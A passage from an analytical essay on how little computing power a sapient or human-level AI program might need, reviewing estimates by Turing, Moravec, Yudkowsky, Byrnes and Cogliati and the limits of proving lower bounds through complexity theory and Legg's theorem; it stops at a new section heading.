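Hanson's main example is the artificial ear, which some 200,000 people were using when he wrote. A microphone picks up sound, a processor turns it into electrical pulses, and electrodes deliver them to the auditory nerve. None of these parts simulates the tissue of the ear. Hanson expects that someone with one natural and one artificial ear could tell them apart, but the artificial one is good enough for most practical purposes. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a later interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he adds that engineers have built working replacements for many of the organs that exchange signals with the brain.

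He also points out that people keep most of their abilities after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with their neurotransmitters. This is weaker evidence than the artificial ear, because people can tolerate a change in something they can't do without, just as they can think with a slight fever but not without any body heat.

Thompson's evolved chips, some of which worked only at a certain room temperature, show that selection doesn't always isolate signals from their surroundings. But those chips evolved in a laboratory, where the temperature hardly varied. Brains evolved in animals that got hot, hungry, ill and hurt, so selection for robustness was much stronger.

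The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whose earlier criticism prompted Hanson's post, objects in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (2011) that engineers didn't make artificial ears by scanning natural ones. They already knew how to turn sound into electricity, and they built a different device to do it. This is a good objection to the claim that people could emulate a brain without understanding it. Hanson answers that they would need only a decent signal-processing model of each type of cell. On the question of a minimum, though, Lee's example supports Hanson's side, because engineers who understood the ear's function could leave out nearly everything else about it.

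Lee also argues that a system's behaviour may take a lot of computation to calculate even when we know all its parts and rules. His example is protein folding, the process by which a chain of amino acids takes on a three-dimensional shape. He thought that even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, has since predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately. It learned from shapes that scientists had already measured, and it doesn't simulate the atoms as they fold. The amount of computation needed to simulate folding was therefore a poor guide to the amount needed to predict the result. However, AlphaFold did need many measured examples, and it doesn't show how a protein reaches its final shape.

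### Slow, noisy and duplicated parts

Most neurons fire no more than about 200 times a second, so in the half-second someone takes to recognise a face, the brain can carry out only about a hundred steps one after another. It makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. A computer chip, by contrast, can carry out billions of steps in succession each second.

That difference can change the total amount of work. A program can find a name in an alphabetical list of a million by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the name, and repeating. This takes about 20 comparisons, but each depends on the result of the one before. A device with time for only one step would have to compare the name with all million entries at once. If parts of the brain use brute force because neurons are too slow for anything else, an emulation will repeat that extra work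 even on a machine fast enough to avoid it.

On one speculative view, the cerebellum mainly compensates for slow nerve signals. It holds most of the brain's neurons, so if the view is right, much of the computation in a brain emulation goes toward solving a problem that chips don't have.

Neurons are also noisy. If the brain averages the signals of 100 neurons whose errors are independent, the error falls only tenfold. A digital circuit can give a more exact result on the first try, so a program might need one calculation where the brain needs 100 neurons.

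Some duplication has a different cause. The visual cortex has many patches that each analyse a small part of the scene, and many of them detect edges. One patch can't copy another's synapses, so each may have to learn to detect edges separately. A program can store a single edge detector and apply it everywhere. This saves memory but not arithmetic, because the program still has to apply the detector at every point in the image.

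Finally, a whole-brain emulation includes functions that seem to have little to do with reasoning, such as smell and the control of breathing. Rapaport notes that builders who wanted only the cognitive functions would get these too, although he allows that managing the body might contribute to cognition. Leaving them out would probably reduce the computation only modestly, by a factor of about two according to a guess in the essay with the calculator example.

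These savings can overlap, so estimates of them can't simply be multiplied together. For example, a programmer who removed the whole cerebellum could not then count its noisy neurons as a further saving.

### The case for a small saving

Evolution may have left little to improve. Brains use a lot of energy, so an animal that made the same decisions with fewer spikes would need less food. Sandberg cites a calculation that an average of just over three spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the brain has available. The brain has enough energy for at most about one per cent of its neurons to fire at the same time. Natural selection has therefore strongly favoured brains with less useless activity for hundreds of millions of years.

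Computers also have weaknesses that brains don't. Graphics processors are most efficient when multiplying large, full grids of numbers, but most pairs of neurons aren't connected. If only one in ten possible connections exists and a program stores the network as a full grid, nine-tenths of its multiplications are by zero. Saving one resource can also use more of another. For example, a program that stores its knowledge very compactly may have to do more work each time it looks something up.

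These points make it risky to assume a huge saving. But selection reduced the energy that brains use, which is different from the number of operations a computer would need. Selection was also constrained because, as Sandberg points out, biology can build only with living cells, and an organism has to build itself from the inside. Some useful calculations, such as inverting a large matrix, need information from all over a network at once. A program can do them directly, while neurons that respond only to local signals would have to approximate them.

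Selection has also had much less time to work on some abilities than on others. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but people have been doing algebra for only a few thousand. A program is therefore likely to improve on the brain's efficiency most easily in formal reasoning and least easily in the brain's oldest skills. A sapient program would also need to learn from experience, and if brains already do that with about as little computation as possible, learning could account for most of the computation the program needs.

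Even if the brain's method of thinking is the best possible, so that A/M is exactly one, R/A could still be large, because simulating neurons on a chip might be a very inefficient way to run that method. Anyone claiming that the total saving is small would have to show that both ratios are small.

### Treating emulation as necessary

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human-level AI is impossible because nobody can emulate a brain. This follows only if emulation is necessary, and according to Rapaport, they do hold that a software emulation of the human brain is the "only way" to engineer technology with human-level intelligence.

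Landgrebe and Smith's argument is valid with that premise, so its success depends largely on whether the premise is true. They say they reject the alternatives later in their book. But Rapaport finds that they treat the brain, the "neurocognitive system" and intelligence as the same thing. If these were the same, it would follow trivially that nothing could be intelligent without reproducing a brain. One aim of AI research is to find out whether a program could get the same results in another way.

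People can doubt emulation without making this assumption. In a comment under his own post, Lee wrote that if strong AI ever arrives, he expects it to come from people who understand how the brain works at a high level and then write conventional software from scratch.

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss made a numerical version of the same mistake. He argued that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than ten terawatts, while a brain uses about ten watts. He calculated that closing this gap would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or about 120 years at one doubling every three years. Sandberg disputes the figures. Ten terawatts would power about 4 × 10^20 operations a second on average computers of the time, which is more than most estimates of what the brain performs. Efficiency had also been doubling about every 1.6 years, which would reduce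 the wait to just over 60 years.

Better figures would not fix Krauss's argument, because he assumes that a machine must do as much computing as a brain to perform the same mental tasks. Sandberg replies that an AI designed from scratch might only have to process high-level representations, without the billions of neural firings that underlie them in a brain. He calls the brain "merely a proof of existence" that systems so effective are possible, and other systems could be far more or less efficient.

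The brain is a reasonable starting point for guessing how much computing AI will need, as long as it isn't treated as a minimum. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and call this their best anchor. They accept that AI might need much less, because its designers face fewer constraints than evolution did, or much more, because early versions of anything are poor. They give an 80 per cent chance that the requirement is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, a range from about 10^16 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Although they think transformative AGI by 2043 is very unlikely, they don't claim that AI requires computers that can match a brain.

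### Treating hardware as sufficient

The opposite mistake is to expect AI to arrive as soon as computers are as powerful as brains. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known forecast of this type. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, which he credits with about a million detections of edges or motion, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

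100 × 10^6 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up the estimate for the retina gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. Moravec expected supercomputers to pass this speed within a decade and cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s.

Moravec was estimating the computing power needed for very efficient programs that do the work of whole groups of neurons, not for an emulation. His figure allows only about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he says is probably too few to simulate one. His calculation assumes that the rest of the brain is like the retina and that somebody will write those programs.

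The hardware arrived on time. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to sustain 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly ten times Moravec's figure, but nobody had a sapient program to run on it. The lack of a program doesn't show that his figure was too low, since one may have been possible even though nobody knew how to write it.

A 2021 critique of such forecasts, written as an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and others, explains that they leave out changes in how much computing AI needs. Let H(t) be the computing available in year t, and N(t) the computing needed by the best AI program that people know how to write that year. Human-level AI becomes possible when H(t) reaches N(t). Moravec could plot H(t), but N(t) depends on how much people know about thinking and programming, and on how far that knowledge reduces the computing they need, and nobody could plot either of those. The brain's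 computing power is fixed, while N(t) changes as people learn, so there is no particular reason for the two to be equal when AI arrives.

The critique also compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use energy so differently from brains that the figure is useless for forecasting AI, and they may use computation just as differently.

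Hardware still has some bearing on timing, because more computing power lets people succeed with cruder programs and test more of them. Moravec describes how robot vision progressed from following a white line at a million instructions a second to following roads at 100 million. He also describes how programs for reading text came to rely on learning from examples as computers got faster. Faster hardware therefore makes AI more likely, but we can't use it to work out a date.

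### Limits of the upper bound

The claim that M is at most R depends on the emulation working. If a model of spikes and synapses at 10^18 FLOP/s reproduced human abilities, 10^18 would be an upper bound on M. If the model failed because it left out some essential chemistry, 10^18 would no longer be a bound, and the next candidate might be 10^22 or 10^25. M would be the same in either case, because it depends on which programs are possible, not on whether one model succeeds. Until somebody runs a successful emulation, every figure for R is an estimate.

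The bound also covers only the computation needed to run the program. An emulation would inherit decades of learning from the scan of an adult's brain, but a program written from scratch would have to get its knowledge in some other way. Moravec suggested that factories could train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, and then copy the results into each robot. The robot's own computer might be well below R while the factory's was far above it.

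The first sapient systems that people build could need more computing power than a brain emulation, because their designers may have missed some principle that the brain uses and made up for it with more computation. If the first such system needed 10^25 FLOP/s, an emulation could still need only 10^18, and an undiscovered program could need much less than either.

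## How small a machine has been thought sufficient?

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) contains one of the earliest guesses. It describes the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer with 10^9 bits of storage (125 megabytes, about a fifth of a compact disc) would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

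Estimates of the brain's storage in Turing's time ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He preferred the lower figures, and he thought that people use only a small fraction of their storage for higher thinking and most of it to retain what they have seen. He would therefore be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 digits to play the imitation game, at any rate if the human player was blind. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 digits.

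He also thought that computers were already fast enough, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. This is the weakest part of his reasoning, because a brain has 86 billion neurons working at once, while a computer of 1950 did one thing at a time. A thousandfold advantage in each part could not make up the difference unless the program did far less work than the brain. Five minutes of typed conversation is also a much lower standard than sapience, since the machine doesn't have to learn a trade or carry out a plan that takes weeks. So 125 megabytes could be enough for the game but too little for a sapient program.

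John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, made a similar claim about speed in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). In his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, if only we knew how to program them. The fastest computer of the mid-1970s, the Cray-1, could do about 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s. Even if emulating a brain at normal speed takes only 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the Cray-1 would be about 60,000 times too slow. McCarthy must therefore have expected a good program to need far less computation than a simulated brain, but he offered no calculation to support this.

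### Yudkowsky's 286

The lowest well-known estimate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. In a 2021 conversation, he said that a superintelligence could probably run human-level thought at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with clumsier movements. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers, after a hundred or a thousand years, got artificial general intelligence (AGI) to run on a home computer from 1995. Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the essay with the calculator example, quotes both claims, and Byrnes knew of no written justification for either.

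One objection is that the chip is too slow for vision. Small greyscale video, at 320 by 240 pixels and 30 images a second, delivers about 2.3 million pixels a second. A fast 286 ran at 12.5 million clock cycles a second and took seven cycles to add two numbers. A single addition for each pixel would therefore take about 16 million cycles a second, more than the chip has.

A forum commenter worked out what this would mean for catching a ball thrown from a few metres away. The chip would take 3.3 seconds to run a simple filter over three images, and by then the ball would have landed. Another commenter, who had programmed computer vision, replied that a program could check one pixel in sixteen to find the important objects, then examine only the area around them. Filtering a sixteenth of the pixels would take about 0.2 seconds. Human eyes similarly see sharply only in a patch about one degree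 across.

This objection concerns eyesight, which sapience does not require, since blind people are sapient. Turing had already allowed for this by imagining a blind player. Hearing takes much less computation than sight. Telephone-quality sound consists of 8,000 numbers a second, so the chip would have about 1,500 cycles for each one, and a program that communicated by text would need even less processing.

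Byrnes's own objection is that a 286 can address at most 16 megabytes of memory, and his hunch is that the world is too complicated for anyone to manage with so little knowledge. The chip also seems too slow to make up for this by working things out as needed. The lack of knowledge matters for sapience, because people can't plan or understand much without knowing a lot. Sixteen megabytes is about an eighth of what Turing allowed for his game. But nobody has shown that it is too little, and a disk could hold knowledge the program didn't need at the moment, although fetching it would be slow.

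The gap in speed is harder to explain away. A 286 can do about 1.8 million additions a second, at seven cycles each. If the brain uses 10^13 operations a second to think, Yudkowsky's first claim requires a method that does the same thinking with less than one five-millionth of the operations.

Yudkowsky has given a general argument that large savings exist, which Jacob Cannell quotes and criticises in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. It starts from the fact that chips are faster than neurons. Some tasks, like searching an alphabetical list, take far fewer operations on a machine fast enough to do them as a long series of steps. Yudkowsky argues that doing steps in parallel never gives a similar saving, so a skilled builder who can use long series should need fewer operations in total. This is a good reason to expect some saving, but not a factor of five million. He also argues that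 neurons use about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires, but that doesn't help us work out how many instructions a mind needs.

Cannell doubts that software will suddenly become many times more efficient. He points to video games, where programmers have repeatedly learned to use the full power of new hardware within a few years. They reached the limits of the old Atari machines long ago, and he thinks no engineer is likely to make a modern game engine run on one. He adds that hundreds of millions of years of evolution produced similar kinds of brain in distantly related lineages.

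The comparison with games is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it seems. A modern game has to draw millions of pixels many times a second, which sets a minimum amount of work, and nobody knows of a similar minimum for reasoning. Cannell and Yudkowsky could also both be right, because Cannell is arguing against a sudden improvement, over days or months, whereas Yudkowsky allowed human programmers up to a thousand years.

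### Byrnes's gaming computer

Byrnes makes a more modest claim and supports it with calculations. He is 75 per cent confident that a high-end gaming computer from January 2023 with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He is 85 per cent confident that a gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run one at no less than a fifth of human speed.

The estimate covers only running the program. It assumes that people have spent about three years improving such programs since learning how to write one. By "human-level" he means able to invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. That is a much higher standard than sapience, so if he is right about the card, it should be more than enough for an ordinary adult mind.

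For the arithmetic, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method of counting spikes and argues for values near the bottom of each range. He takes 10^14 synapses, because Carlsmith's higher figure seems to rest on an unexplained number in a talk. He thinks that 0.1 spikes a second is a better average than one, and he allows one FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse, because on one model of cortical neurons their branches do little more than combine signals with "and" and "or". The result is

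10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s.

He then calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit, and the card can do 8.3 × 10^13.

This leaves a comfortable margin only if his low values are right. At one spike a second and 100 FLOP per spike, both of which Carlsmith considers plausible, the same synapses would need 10^16 FLOP/s, about 120 times what the card can do. Byrnes also expects a program that used the brain's methods directly to need perhaps 100 times less computing than one that simulated neurons, which would bring 10^16 back down to 10^14. He admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100.

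In December 2025 he added an example that makes such a factor easier to believe. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly struggled to make his emulator keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer, but less exact emulators had worked well on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. If clock speed is a fair measure, giving up perfect accuracy reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 120. However, the less exact emulators usually needed special fixes for particular games, and their programmers knew exactly what a game was supposed to do.

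When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate of 108 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus was that AGI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, which is 3,000 times his upper limit. The only specific argument he found in their discussion for such a high number was that evolution had probably brought neurons within a factor of a hundred or so of Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit. Byrnes replies that the brain's energy use is a poor guide to how much it computes, because a nerve fibre spends energy all along its length just to carry a signal, which involves no erasing.

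### How much does a person remember?

The program would also need enough memory to store a person's knowledge. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on the card. He based this on a comparison with GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion adjustable numbers. He guessed engineers could compress it to 100 gigabytes without much harm, and that it would still hold 100 times as much vocabulary, gossip and general knowledge as any person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up one gigabyte. He thinks it occupies about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold 10 gigabytes.

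As a check, Byrnes notes that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, which seems high to him if anything. Ten gigabytes is also only about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which he thinks is plausible because synapses do calculations as well as store information. If the brain needs the same fact in a thousand different calculations, it may need a thousand synapses to represent it.

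One commenter objected that Byrnes assumes his conclusion by taking it for granted that a language model of that period already stored everything human-level language requires, which is the hardest part of the question. Byrnes thinks people do better than such models mainly because they are better at working out what to do when they don't already know, and that this doesn't take much stored information. If he is wrong, GPT-3 is a poor guide to how much storage is needed.

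The psychologist Thomas Landauer had arrived at a much lower figure without comparing people to computers. (The limit on erasing bits is named after the physicist Rolf Landauer.) In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), he used experiments on reading and recognition to estimate how many bits people retain from each second of study, then allowed for forgetting and scaled the result up to a lifetime. This and other methods gave totals of around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, the same as Turing's guess for the imitation game and an eightieth of Byrnes's figure. The experiments tested what people can recall or recognise, so the total may leave out much of what they need to see or walk.

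Exceptional memories suggest that brains can hold more. Kim Peek, an American, reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At about a megabyte each, that is 9 gigabytes. In June 2024, after a commenter reminded him of Peek, Byrnes wrote that his limit of 10 gigabytes now seemed shaky and that he was more comfortable with 100. The books alone don't require that increase, since Byrnes estimated that compression might reduce them to 3 gigabytes. But Peek also memorised telephone directories, which are harder to compress, and nobody knows how much else he stored.

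A hundred gigabytes of knowledge would not fit on the card, since Byrnes had assumed 16 gigabytes of memory and an RTX 4090 has 24. The card can read its own memory at 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could go through 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. It could go through 100 gigabytes ten times a second if it all fit, but most of the data would have to sit in the computer's main memory. The connection to main memory carries roughly 32 gigabytes a second, so a single pass through everything would take about three seconds.

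Byrnes answers in a footnote that the change makes little difference because he had already left plenty of room for error. He had left room in the arithmetic, but little in the card's memory. He makes a better defence earlier, where he argues that people don't search everything they know each time they think. He imagines Alice showing Bob a painting and asking what it reminds him of. Bob has no idea until she mentions a silly drawing she made of him at school, and then he sees the likeness at once. If his brain had compared the painting with all his memories, he wouldn't have needed the hint. A program that worked the same way could keep most of its knowledge on a disk and fetch a little at a time.

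Peek's memory is also evidence of how much a brain can hold, but a sapient program needs only as much memory as an ordinary adult uses, and most adults have never memorised a telephone directory. The revised figure therefore weakens Byrnes's argument that whatever a brain stores will fit on the card, without showing that a sapient program needs 100 gigabytes.

His other correction, which may matter more, was that he had confused the useful information in a memory with its capacity. A huge language model trained on a single word has an enormous capacity but contains almost no useful information. Byrnes now suspects that spare capacity helps with learning, because it lets the brain keep track of a vast number of unlikely ideas in case evidence for one of them builds up. Landauer speculated in 1986 that people retrieve facts so flexibly because their brains have far more capacity than the facts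 require.

Sapience includes the ability to learn, so a sapient program can't simply discard this extra capacity once its training is over. Byrnes agrees that a real AGI would have to keep learning. He guesses that these unlikely ideas play a part in less than one per cent of the signals passing through synapses, so a much smaller store would be enough for the rest. He left his 75 and 85 per cent figures unchanged, but no measurement supports the one per cent.

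### One card or a hundred?

Cannell puts the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes, which would fill the memory of more than 400 RTX 4090 cards. He read a draft of Byrnes's essay and, according to Byrnes, objected that a compressed memory takes more computation to use. A reply in the comments, which closely matches Cannell's published views, applies this objection to the RTX 4090.

The card reaches 10^14 FLOP/s only on large, full grids of numbers, where it uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations. When it runs a single mind at normal speed, each connection strength has only one incoming signal to act on at a time, so the card uses each strength only once per fetch. If each calculation needs one byte from memory, 10^14 calculations a second need 10^14 bytes a second, but the card can supply only 10^12. A model with 10^14 synapses would therefore need about 100 cards for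 bandwidth alone.

Another commenter, who works on chips for running AI programs, also thought memory was the main difficulty. He estimated that 17 of Nvidia's data-centre cards could in theory do the arithmetic for a brain, but that storing the strengths of its synapses would take about 960.

Byrnes replies that a program need not store a number for every synapse. The cortex contains columns of about 100 closely connected neurons, and a programmer who understood what a column does might write it as one unit, without simulating its neurons. Where the brain represents something by a scattered pattern of active cells, a program could use a serial number.

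The person who replied in the comments anticipates this. They accept that the brain's information would probably fit in far less than 10^14 bytes, but hold that compact programs are never also the fastest to run. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but a computer has to use the whole network to find the colour of one point. A larger file arranged like an index lets the computer go almost straight to the right entry. On this view, the brain can do so little work for each thought because it has so many synapses.

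Byrnes tests this idea on GPT-3, which is far more compact than the brain. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through the model takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. If the brain does 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it handles language and general knowledge, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, then a thought takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP. GPT-3 would then use a tenth of the brain's computation, whereas Cannell's argument predicts that it should use more. The commenter instead estimates 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain and about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for GPT-3, which makes the two roughly equal, and adds that the brain learned language from perhaps a hundredth of the data.

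This comparison can't settle the question, because changing one uncertain number by a factor of ten reverses the result, and it isn't clear that a pass through GPT-3 achieves as much as a human thought. The figure of 100 cards applies to a program that reproduces each of the brain's connections. If such a program worked, 100 cards' worth of bandwidth would be enough, but a different program might still run on a single card. To rule that out, Cannell would have to show that every compact program must do extra work because it is compact, and he has examples of this but no proof.

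Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he guesses that something like one gaming card would be enough to train a human-level AGI from scratch as well as run it. He bases this largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and refers readers to the 2023 essay for some of his reasoning.

### Cogliati's safe computers

Josh Cogliati approaches the question from the other end. In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, he looks for a computer so limited that people could safely run any program on it, even one that arrived from an unknown alien civilisation. He ranks five machines:

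| Machine | Memory | Speed (FLOP/s) | Cogliati's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 home computer | 64 kilobytes | 2.5 × 10^4 | Almost certainly safe |
| Cray-1 supercomputer | 8 megabytes | 1.6 × 10^8 | Probably safe from creating AGI by accident |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | 4 gigabytes | 1.35 × 10^10 | Unknown |
| IBM's Watson (2011) | 16 terabytes | 8 × 10^13 | Probably dangerous |
| A top-ten supercomputer | 1,000 terabytes | 6 × 10^16 | Almost certainly dangerous |

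The fastest machine in the table is 2.4 trillion times as fast as the slowest. Cogliati acknowledges that this is a huge safety margin but doesn't know how to reduce it without a better theory.

He places the supercomputers at the dangerous end because of an estimate that 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s would be enough to emulate a brain. He compares Watson with LaMDA, a Google language model that he considered close to AGI. He estimates that Watson could have trained LaMDA in under a year, but his calculation uses the speed of only one of the 1,024 chips that Google ran for 57.7 days. The full training would take Watson about 140 years. Watson could easily have held a trained copy of LaMDA in memory, but that is weak evidence of danger unless LaMDA really was close to AGI.

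At the safe end, he asks what a dangerous program would have to do. To manipulate people, it would need fluent language. An adult knows about 20,000 words, and even a plain list of 10,000 common English words takes 75,880 bytes, more than the Commodore's entire memory. To manipulate its surroundings, it would need to predict them. Describing a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 molecules before and after a change, using nine four-byte numbers per molecule each time, takes 72,000 bytes, which also exceeds the Commodore's memory.

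Only the argument about language has much to do with sapience, since people reason and plan without being able to track a thousand molecules in their heads. Even that argument has some gaps. Cogliati says that the words wouldn't fit "without compression" and that a disk drive would act as extra memory, though a slow one. He extends the argument to 512 kilobytes by noting that language programs commonly represent each word by at least 100 numbers. At one byte per number, 512 kilobytes holds only about 5,000 words. But this assumes that a sapient program would store words the way present programs do.

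Cogliati's case for the Cray-1 relies on experience. The machine is about half a century old, and ordinary desktop computers were as powerful by the late 1990s, so a great many programmers have had the chance to create AGI on a machine like it, and none has. This supports his claim that nobody is likely to do it by accident. It doesn't count for much against McCarthy, who thought that such machines were fast enough but that people didn't know how to program them. Cogliati also notes that a fruit fly's brain, with about 50 million synapses, has roughly the memory of a Cray-1 and arguably more computing power, yet evolution hasn't produced a general intelligence of that size. But evolution was limited to neurons, and it selected for flies that survived and bred.

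Cogliati has since called both Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's estimates reasonable. He wrote that people might have to go back to the home computers of about 1985 to be sure that no computer could run an AGI.

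## Can a minimum be proved?

Turing, Yudkowsky, Byrnes and Cogliati estimated how small a machine could run a sapient program, but none proved that a smaller one would fail. A proof would start from an exactly defined task that every sapient system can perform. It would then show that no program can perform it on a machine below a certain speed, or with less than a certain amount of memory.

### The missing definition

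Sorting is exactly defined, because the output must contain the same items as the input, in order. Sapience has no such definition. An adult can reason and plan in an open-ended range of situations, and nobody can write down which responses would be good enough in all of them. A fixed exam would be exact, but a program that stored the answers would pass it. Turing's imitation game is exact enough for an experiment, but proving anything about it would require a mathematical description of the interrogators, since what fools them depends on how they think.

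A partial way around this is to look for the minimum computing needed for a smaller task that every sapient system can do, since sapience must take at least as much. A mathematician could choose an exactly defined task that adults can do, such as long multiplication with pencil and paper. But the abilities that are easy to define exactly tend to need very little computing, as with multiplication, which a pocket calculator can do. Nobody has an exact definition of following a conversation or planning a journey, which seem to need much more.

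### Why lower bounds are rare

Mathematicians can seldom prove how much computing a task needs, even when the task is precisely defined, but they have done so for sorting. A thousand items can be in about 4 × 10^2567 different orders. Each comparison between two items has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. A program therefore needs at least 8,530 comparisons to distinguish all the possible orders. Merge sort needs fewer than 10,000, which is close to this minimum.

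But this proof covers only programs that sort by comparing items. If the items are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, a program can put each one in the box with its number and then read out the boxes in order. This program never compares two items, so the minimum doesn't apply to it.

The minimum running times proved so far for programs of every kind are far below what researchers expect. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, considers problems that a computer can solve using memory proportional to n, the length of the input. Most researchers believe that some of these problems need more time than any fixed power of n. Earlier work had proved only that some of them need time proportional to n log n on machines more general than a single-tape Turing machine. For an input of a million bits, that is about 20 million steps. Williams raises the bound to nearly n², or about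 a trillion steps, but only for Turing machines with several tapes. One problem that needs this long is deciding whether a given program will halt within a given memory limit.

Mathematicians can prove much larger minimums for tasks that they design to be hard. Hartmanis and Hopcroft (1971) explain the method, diagonalisation, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*. For any computable limit on the number of steps, mathematicians can define a function that differs, on at least one input, from the output of each program that stays within the limit. No such program can therefore compute the function. The method relies on the freedom to choose the function. Sapience is whatever adults can do, and nobody has found a task of this type within it.

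### Reading, writing and remembering

Every program must at least read the parts of its input that its answer depends on and write its output. Someone reading 250 words a minute takes in about 25 characters a second, which even a Commodore 64 can handle easily. Sandberg mentions the view that what really matters in human thought is a conscious bandwidth of 40 bits a second or less. At Cogliati's figure of 25,000 FLOP/s, the Commodore could spend about 600 operations on each of those bits. This minimum is weak because it leaves out whatever the program does between reading and writing, which is where nearly all the work would be.

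A program must also store any knowledge that it can't work out or look up. It can recalculate the 12 times table when needed, but it can't calculate the capital of Mongolia. The exact measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. There are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter strings, so at least one string of each length has no shorter description. If a sapient program had to know a billion incompressible bits, it would need at least about a billion bits of storage.

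It is unclear what a sapient program has to know. Thomas Landauer estimated that people retain about 10^9 bits over a lifetime, which may be much more than they need in order to think. Two sapient adults who grew up in different countries may know very few of the same facts.

Proofs that knowledge can't be compressed also have a limit. Gregory Chaitin showed that any consistent set of axioms can prove that a string needs a program of at least a given length only up to some fixed number of bits. Suppose the axioms could prove, for some string, that no program shorter than a billion bits produces it. Then a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one like that, and print the string. That short program would produce the string, so the proof would be false. Most long strings are incompressible, but nobody can prove this from the axioms for any particular string longer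 than the limit.

### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved a limit that is more relevant to sapience because it concerns learning. It applies to predictors, which are programs that read an endless sequence of ones and zeros and guess each bit before seeing it. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it always guesses correctly. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

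Let p be a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, and let K(p) be the length of the shortest program that does what p does. According to Legg's theorem,

K(p) ≥ n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p. A predictor that can learn everything up to a certain complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

The proof uses diagonalisation. For any predictor, we can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each bit it predicts. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong. The program is the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity greater than n, so the predictor's own complexity must be at least about n.

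A program that could learn every sequence of complexity up to a billion bits would have to be about a billion bits long, but this doesn't show that a program matching people must be that long, because people can't learn all those sequences. A few hundred bytes of code are enough for a cipher whose output looks random, and nobody shown the output would learn to continue it.

Legg's own results answer the objection that this is only because people run out of time and paper. One short predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2^n steps to generate, for all large enough n. At the 300th bit, that limit is about 10^90 steps, so only sequences too slow for anyone to generate in practice can require a complex predictor. An immortal person with endless paper could follow the short predictor's instructions, but this would show only that a short program can do the same.

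The short predictor is too slow to use, however. It guesses the 51st bit by running every program of up to 50 bits for 2^51 steps each, or about 5 × 10^30 steps in total. A computer doing 10^18 steps a second would take 160,000 years.

Legg adds that his argument also applies to running time. A predictor that can learn every sequence generated within a certain time per bit must itself take about that long per bit. In effect, no machine can learn to predict every other machine that runs as fast as it does. People can't predict one another this well either, so sapience doesn't require this ability.

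A more demanding definition of sapience would make Legg's theorem relevant, but then nobody could prove that a program met that definition. Using an argument like Chaitin's, Legg proves that once n is larger than roughly 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. People might still build such a program and see it succeed in many tests.

### Energy per erased bit

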